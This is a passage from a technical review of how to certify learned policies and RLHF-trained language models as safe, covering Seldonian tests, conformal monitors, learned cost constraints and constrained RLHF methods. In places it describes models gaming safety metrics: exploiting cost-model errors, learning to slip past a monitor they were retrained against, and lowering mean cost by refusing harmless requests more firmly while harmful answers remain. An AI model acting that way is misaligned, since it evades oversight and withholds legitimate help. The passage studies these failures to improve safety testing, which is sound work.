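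Episodes from one policy share its weights, and therefore its mistakes, so only the three training runs count as independent observations. If all three produce safe policies, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 63%, compared with 56% from the approximate Wilson interval in the previous section. Showing that at most 10% of runs are unsafe would take 29 runs, all safe.

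GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, always with seed 0, so their 10,000 episodes support conclusions about those policies, not about the algorithms. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies programs that AI agents repeatedly revise, applies similar reasoning to its 14 cases in which every available version of a program failed and an unsafe one stayed in use. Because the cases came from only three model lineages, the paper does not count them as 14 independent failures.

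### Separate data for choosing and testing

The Seldonian approach builds the safety test into the learning algorithm. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named it after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and the journal *Science* published a later version in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. If an algorithm a receives random data D and returns the policy a(D), it must satisfy

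$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where g measures undesirable behaviour and a positive value means that the policy is unacceptable. The probability concerns the data, so δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. How often an acceptable policy may misbehave depends on g. For a chance constraint, one can set g to the policy's violation probability minus ε. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, states the two numbers separately in its guarantee: with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of breaking the safety constraints or falling short of a promised reward is at most ε.

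A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows.

1. Split the data into two parts. In their main example, Thomas and colleagues use 20% to choose a policy and 80% to test it.
2. Use the first part to choose the candidate with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the existing policy.

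The data must be split because a search through many candidates tends to select those that look safe by luck. If the algorithm chooses from |Θ| candidates and tests them all on the same data, the probability of returning an unsafe one can be as high as δ|Θ|. With a δ of 5%, this bound reaches 100% at 20 candidates. After a split, the test data has no influence on which candidate is chosen, so the probability of returning an unsafe one is at most δ.

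An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" also meets the requirement, so the number of refusals matters, and it depends partly on the bound. Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any quantity with a known range. It would need 600 clean episodes to show that the violation probability is at most 5%, while the exact binomial bound would need 59. They also propose "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which need less data because they use approximate tests such as Student's t-test. These tests are risky when violations are rare, since a t-test on a sample with no violations gives an upper bound of zero.

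Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where it had to adjust a patient's insulin doses without increasing the average prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that did increase it, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, so by the exact bound its failure rate in this simulator is below 1.5%. It found improvements using three to six months of data. Its guarantee still applied to an average over days. To limit how often bad days occur, the user would have to score each day as 0 or 1, an option Thomas and colleagues describe.

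*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) reports that later work has extended the approach to environments that change over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends it to language models.

### Conformal thresholds for learned safety scores

Conformal prediction sets a threshold for a learned score so that the score errs at a known rate, even if the model behind it is poor. For example, a monitor might give each planned stretch of actions a danger score and compare it with the scores of 19 stretches that are known to be unsafe and were not used to train the monitor. The robot may carry out a new stretch only if it scores lower than all 19. If the new stretch is also unsafe and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the probability that it ranks lowest and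 the robot carries out the stretch is at most 1/20.

The argument requires the old examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) defines as having a joint distribution that doesn't change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. That paper applies the idea to learned safety filters, and *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that might spill the contents of a bottle. If trajectories are exchangeable, the robot's monitor has a probability of at most α of accepting a stretch of actions that causes a spill. This limit applies to each stretch separately. If an episode contained 20 dangerous stretches, and the monitor missed each one independently with a probability of 5%, at least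 one would get through 64% of the time.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 examples that someone might have collected. If the examples are independent, the miss rate for one particular set has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of exceeding 5%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 examples, the same number as in the binomial test. *Learn then Bet* (2026) points out that exchangeability alone does not generally give such an assurance for the data actually collected, but independent sampling does if the method keeps calibration data separate, as this one does.

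Exchangeability often fails in reinforcement learning because successive steps of an episode depend on one another. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) therefore uses an adaptive version of conformal prediction that keeps updating the threshold while the system runs. Retraining the policy against the monitor also breaks exchangeability, because the agent's remaining unsafe actions are then mostly ones the monitor misses. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) applies conformal prediction to learned constraints in optimisation, and its basic coverage result also assumes that a new point is exchangeable with the calibration data.

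Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with the change of policy explicitly. They start from a safe policy π₀ with recorded violations and reweight the records to estimate the expected loss ℓ of a new policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\,\ell(x,a)\Big].$$

If the new policy takes a shortcut ten times as often as the old one in the same situation, each recorded shortcut counts ten times. The method caps this ratio, starting very low to keep the agent close to the safe policy. It raises the cap only while the estimated risk plus a safety margin stays within the user's limit.

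The resulting guarantee covers expected loss, which equals the violation probability if each loss is 0 or 1. Like the 5% in the monitor example, this expected loss is an average over possible calibration data. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological sequences. They did not test it on robots with constraints learned from demonstrations. The method also requires the safe policy's action probabilities, which human demonstrations don't include.

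### When the test uses a learned cost

If nobody knows the true cost, the tester may have to count violations of the learned constraint instead. The test then gives a bound for the wrong event. Suppose the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one with probability 0.9, and the policy breaks the learned constraint in at most 5% of episodes. When the learned constraint is strict enough, every true violation also breaks it, so true violations occur in at most 5% of episodes. When it is too loose, every episode could be a violation. Together,

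$$P(\text{true violation})\ \le\ 0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.05=14.5\%.$$

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) combines the error rates of two safety guarantees with the same formula, a + e − ae. More test episodes reduce only one of the two terms:

| Probability that the learned constraint is strict enough | Breaks it in at most 5% of episodes | At most 1% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
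| 70% | 33.5% | 30.7% | 30% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 5.95% | 1.99% | 1% |

The first row corresponds to the confidence level that Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues used in most of their experiments. As the section on learned constraints explained, that level may be inaccurate, so even these figures depend on an unproven assumption.

The 14.5% is an average over learned constraints, so an individual user's rate may differ. Nine users in ten have a policy that violates the true constraint in at most 5% of episodes, while the tenth may have one that always violates it. If the 5% comes from a test, it is also uncertain. After 59 test episodes without a violation, there is a 10% chance that the constraint is too loose and a 5% chance that the test is misleading, so the user can be only 85% confident that the probability of violating the true constraint is at most 5%.

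This calculation doesn't have to depend on the learned constraint if someone who can recognise true violations labels new, randomly chosen episodes of the finished policy. If 59 episodes are all labelled safe, the true violation probability is at most 5% with 95% confidence. For TraCeS, which aims for nine safe episodes in ten, 29 safe labels would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that one policy meets the target. More demonstrations can't replace these labels, because they show the expert's behaviour and not the policy's. Labels used to train the constraint can't either, for the same reason that Seldonian algorithms split their data.

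The labeller should check a random sample of the episodes that the learned constraint accepts, because these include the violations it misses. Checking only the flagged episodes would reduce the labelling, but it can show only that the constraint is too strict, not that it is too loose. If the labeller overlooks one violation in ten, 59 episodes without a reported violation support a limit of 5.6% (5% divided by 0.9), and someone has to measure that error rate separately.

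### Retesting, selection and changed conditions

The binomial bound is valid for a single planned test. GS and colleagues suggest starting with few episodes and adding more only while the policy can still pass. This saves effort, but it raises the error rate unless the tester corrects for the repeated checks. Suppose a tester stops and accepts the policy if it has no violations after 59 episodes, at most one after 93, at most two after 124 or at most three after 153. If a policy's violation probability is just over 5%, each check alone would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time, but the four together would pass it about 10.6% of the time. To avoid this, the tester can fix N in advance or divide δ among the planned checks. With four checks at 98.75% confidence each, the first would require 86 episodes without a violation.

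Picking the best seed causes the same problem. If a team trains ten policies that each have a violation probability just over 5%, there is a 39% chance that at least one completes 59 clean episodes. As Prinster and colleagues note, choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the risk. The team can choose a policy on one set of episodes and test only that policy on a new set. Alternatively, it can apply the Bonferroni correction from the previous section and test all ten at 99.5% confidence, which takes 104 clean episodes each. A team that keeps retraining until a policy passes also has to count the failed attempts.

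Correcting for multiple tests can decide whether an agent passes. GS and colleagues tested each policy in nine conditions, so they divided their δ of 10% by nine. In a Goal task with a car-like robot, the agent trained by TRPO with a multiplier failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes without disturbances. The corrected upper bound was 5.10%, which exceeded the 5% limit. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the agent would have passed.

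The bound applies only to the mix of starting states, sensors and physics in the test episodes, so no correction helps if conditions change after the test. The Goal agent that passed at d = 100 failed in 2.9% of episodes without disturbances. When GS and colleagues added random errors to its observations, sized at 5% of each sensor's range, the failure rate rose to 39%. In most of these failures the robot did not reach the goal, but the share of episodes that exceeded the cost limit also rose, from 2.1% to 11.2%. Noise of the same relative size in the robot's actions made almost no difference.

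A tester who knows how often untested conditions will occur can still bound the violation rate by counting every episode in them as a violation. If a tenth of real episodes occur in untested conditions, a bound of 5% again becomes 14.5%.

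## Average and per-prompt limits in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same choice between average and stricter limits, but they also have to learn the cost, because nobody can write a formula for how harmful a response is. The state is a prompt x, the text a user sends, and the action is the model's whole response y, which ends the episode. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes responses with a high predicted reward more likely.

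### Separate models for help and harm

A detailed answer to a dangerous question may be both helpful and harmful, so a single ranking forces annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

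The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R(x, y). The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model C(x, y) with the loss

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s^+C(x,y^+))+\log\sigma(s^-C(x,y^-))\big].$$

Here y⁺ is the more harmful response of a pair, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model, which Li and colleagues argue may understate severe costs. The second term pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero.

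Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. They considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an expected-cost constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where the average covers both prompts and responses, and d is a setting that makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it, as in the robot tasks.

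Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with little safety training. After each of the first two rounds, they looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of responses that annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This 2023 result showed that a learned cost constraint can work on a language model, but it is weak evidence about the failure rates of later models. The constraint was also uncertain. Annotators agreed on safety 66.53% of the time, and the cost model's accuracy on the safety labels fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second.

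### Ninety safe answers and ten harmful ones

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Ninety of the answers have a learned cost of −5, and the other ten are harmful and cost 20 each. The mean is

$$\frac{90\times(-5)+10\times 20}{100}=-2.5,$$

which meets a limit of zero. It would still do so if each harmful answer cost as much as 45. As the section on average limits explained, a mean limit of zero rules out violations only if costs cannot be negative.

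The parameter d controls only the mean cost, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. With d = 10, the mean must be −10 or lower. The model can reach a mean of −10.6 by lowering the cost of the 90 safe answers to −14, perhaps by refusing harmless requests more firmly, without changing the ten harmful answers.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". It also occurs in trained models. When the researchers applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the mean cost fell to −6.92, but 23% of responses still had a positive cost.

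### Penalising only the violations

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, counts only the part of a cost that lies above zero:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\,C^+(x,y)\big],\qquad C^+=\max(C,0).$$

The formula leaves out the penalty that both RePO and Safe RLHF place on large departures from the starting model. In the example with 100 prompts, the mean of C⁺ is 2, and making the safe answers safer does not change it.

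Each round of training works as follows.

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model divides the answers into safe and unsafe ones.
2. For safe answers, the update considers only reward. For unsafe answers, it gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, cost gets 80% of the weight.
3. The penalty λ rises in proportion to the mean of C⁺, up to a cap.

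For the 100 answers above, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier would fall because the mean cost is below the limit, while RePO's penalty, which never decreases, would rise.

This is stricter than a separate average limit for each prompt, because safe answers to a prompt cannot offset harmful answers to the same prompt. Feasible Actor-Critic applies that kind of average limit to each starting state.

The table shows results for two starting models. "Safe" in the fourth column means a learned cost of zero or less. The last column gives the verdicts of GPT-4, another language model.

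| Starting model | Training | Mean learned cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

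On Alpaca-7B, the two methods have similar mean costs, but RePO's share of unsafe responses is less than half of Safe RLHF's. This improvement probably comes from how costs are distributed across responses rather than from a lower mean. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO also has a much lower mean cost, so a stricter average limit might have closed part of the gap in unsafe responses. RePO's responses earned a slightly higher average reward than the starting models' responses, while Safe RLHF's earned a lower one.

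The cost model used to score these responses was also used in training, which favours any method that has learned to exploit its errors. An independent evaluation with GPT-4 also put RePO ahead, but it used mostly different prompts, so the gap between the last two columns does not measure how often the two judges disagree.

Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to a limit on every response, but only if λ can grow without bound. If λ is capped at 10 and 1% of responses are harmful, each with a cost of 0.5, those responses reduce the objective by only 0.05. Producing them still raises the objective if it increases average reward by more than that. A language model normally gives every sequence of words a nonzero probability, so if any sequence is harmful, the model can't meet an almost-sure constraint exactly unless something blocks that sequence during generation.

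Training also uses only a sample of prompts and responses, and relies on the learned cost to judge them all. Even when judged by that cost, 3.92% of the responses from the best model in the table were unsafe. Someone who sent it 20 prompts drawn at random from the same test set would have a 55% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The test set concentrates on risky topics, so unsafe answers are probably less common in everyday use.

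### High confidence in a low average

Safe RLHF estimates its mean cost from samples, so the true mean may exceed the limit even when the estimate does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with high-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), which applies the Seldonian split from the previous section to prompts.

During training, the candidate model has to meet a pessimistic version of the limit τ:

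$$m+K s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, B is the batch size, n is the number of test prompts, and t is the quantile of Student's t distribution for a confidence of 1 − δ. The factors 4 and 2 worked well in the paper's experiments. The margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the later test.

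With batches of 64, 4,000 test prompts and a δ of 10%, K is about 0.69. The model with 90 answers at −5 and ten at 20 has a standard deviation of 7.5, so its pessimistic cost is −2.5 + 0.69 × 7.5 = 2.7, and it fails a limit of zero. If the 90 safe answers move to −10, the mean is −7 and the standard deviation is 9. The pessimistic cost falls to −0.8 and the model passes, although its ten harmful answers haven't changed. Under Cantelli's inequality, K would have to be 3 to limit the share of harmful responses to 10% for any cost distribution.

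The finished candidate then answers the test prompts. The algorithm returns it only if

$$m+t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le\tau,$$

and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". For the model above and 4,000 test prompts, the left-hand side is about −6.8, so it passes easily. As printed, the algorithm compares this bound with zero even when τ is lower, but the theorem requires a comparison with τ.

The guarantee is

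$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[C]\le\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

so δ limits how often the procedure returns a model whose true mean cost is too high. A high probability that each response is safe would be a different statement, P(C ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε. In the example, further test prompts would make the tester almost certain that the mean is −7, but one response in ten would remain harmful. A binomial bound on the same 4,000 responses, with 400 harmful ones, would put the harmful share at up to 10.6% with 90% confidence and so reject the model for any limit of 10% or less.

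The guarantee assumes that the sample mean has a Gaussian distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. According to the paper, new phrasings and adversarial users can weaken the guarantee.

An average limit also depends on the cost at which a response becomes harmful and on how costs compare between prompts. HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used, so nothing fixes the threshold for harm. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the data don't determine how costs compare between prompts either.

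In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, and an allowed failure rate (δ) of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe on average. The trials resampled the same data, so they weren't independent. If they had been, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the target. Every candidate model passed the safety test, so the trials don't measure how well the test rejects unsafe models.

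Another experiment used HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to train Llama3.2-3B, once for each of five limits. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

### Comparing the tails of two models

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead apply CVaR to the responses with the lowest reward. If the reward also measures helpfulness, some of those responses may be unhelpful rather than harmful. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) covers chance constraints for fine-tuning.

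Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply tail measures to a separate harm cost. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the quantiles of the new model's cost, Q_new, with those of the starting model's cost, Q_ref:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The weights w(q) are the same kind used in the spectral risk measures in the section on the high-cost tail. For example, CVaR over the worst 10% of responses gives those responses a weight of 10. Training estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and gives each response credit according to which quantiles its cost falls below.

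The limit is relative to the starting model. If that model's worst 10% of responses have an average cost of 30, an improvement of κ = 10 still leaves an average of 20. The formula also counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. Suppose the starting model's worst 10% of responses each have a cost of 20, and in the new model half of them have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 100. The left-hand side is 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10, which satisfies the constraint, but the CVaR has risen from 20 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the CVaR falls by at least κ if no quantile gets worse, and they report that these deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

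Each method trained Qwen2.5-3B with three seeds. Safe RLHF limited mean cost to −10, which requires about the same improvement as κ = 10 because the starting model's mean cost was near zero. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each version less or more harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Training | Safe responses, by cost model | HarmBench, less / more harmful |
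|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, weights near one quantile (VaR) | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |

The CVaR version reduced the share of unsafe responses from Safe RLHF's 7% to 3%. It also had a better score for the worst 10%, but its mean cost was higher and its answers had a lower win rate under the reward model. Choosing between the two models by average cost would therefore have favored Safe RLHF, despite its having more than twice as many unsafe responses.

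On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead of 3.7 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviations across seeds (7.8 and 6.6 points), so it may be due to chance. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baselines, but the equal-weight and VaR versions did not beat Safe RLHF.

Even an absolute CVaR limit could allow the remaining 3%, because low-cost responses within the tail can offset high-cost ones. If 3% of responses have a cost of 20 and the next-worst 7% have a cost of −9, the worst 10% average −0.3, which meets a limit of zero.

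### When nobody labels safety separately

All the methods with a separate harm cost need annotators who judge harm apart from helpfulness. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider data in which each person gives only an overall preference. People want different things, such as a fast robot or a slow one, but they share an aversion to unsafe behaviour. Lin and Brown write the reward behind person z's choices as

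$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where r_share is −K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one. When each recording has 50 steps and the personal reward per step is between −1 and 1, the totals for two recordings differ by at most 100, so any K above 100 is enough. In that case, Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons also ranks every safe recording above every unsafe one. The result doesn't cover milder risks that some people would accept for a faster robot.

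The same reward model also learns the majority's other preferences. In one simulated task, most users wanted a robot to stand still, a minority wanted it to move at a speed of 5, and the majority supplied ten times as many comparisons as the minority. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour, but it rewarded standing still too much. Adding it to the reward for a new running task would slow the robot down.

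Choosing how much weight to give the learned reward is difficult too. If an unsafe shortcut gains 10 in the new task's reward and loses 4 in the learned reward, the learned reward needs more than 71% of the weight to deter the agent. At that weight, the majority's wishes also strongly influence the task.

Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences, each reflecting what some users want. A second policy then chooses among these skills to maximise only the new task's reward. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, the combination should as well, whichever users were in the majority. Lin and Brown report much lower safety costs than with the task reward alone, and task performance comparable to methods given the true safety signal.

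Most of these experiments used simulated control tasks, and only a preliminary one used a setup like a language model's. The approach resembles CoCoRL's mixtures of demonstrated policies, but it switches between skills during an episode. A switch may start a skill in a state that no comparison covered, where the skill may not be safe. The method also doesn't let users set a cost limit.
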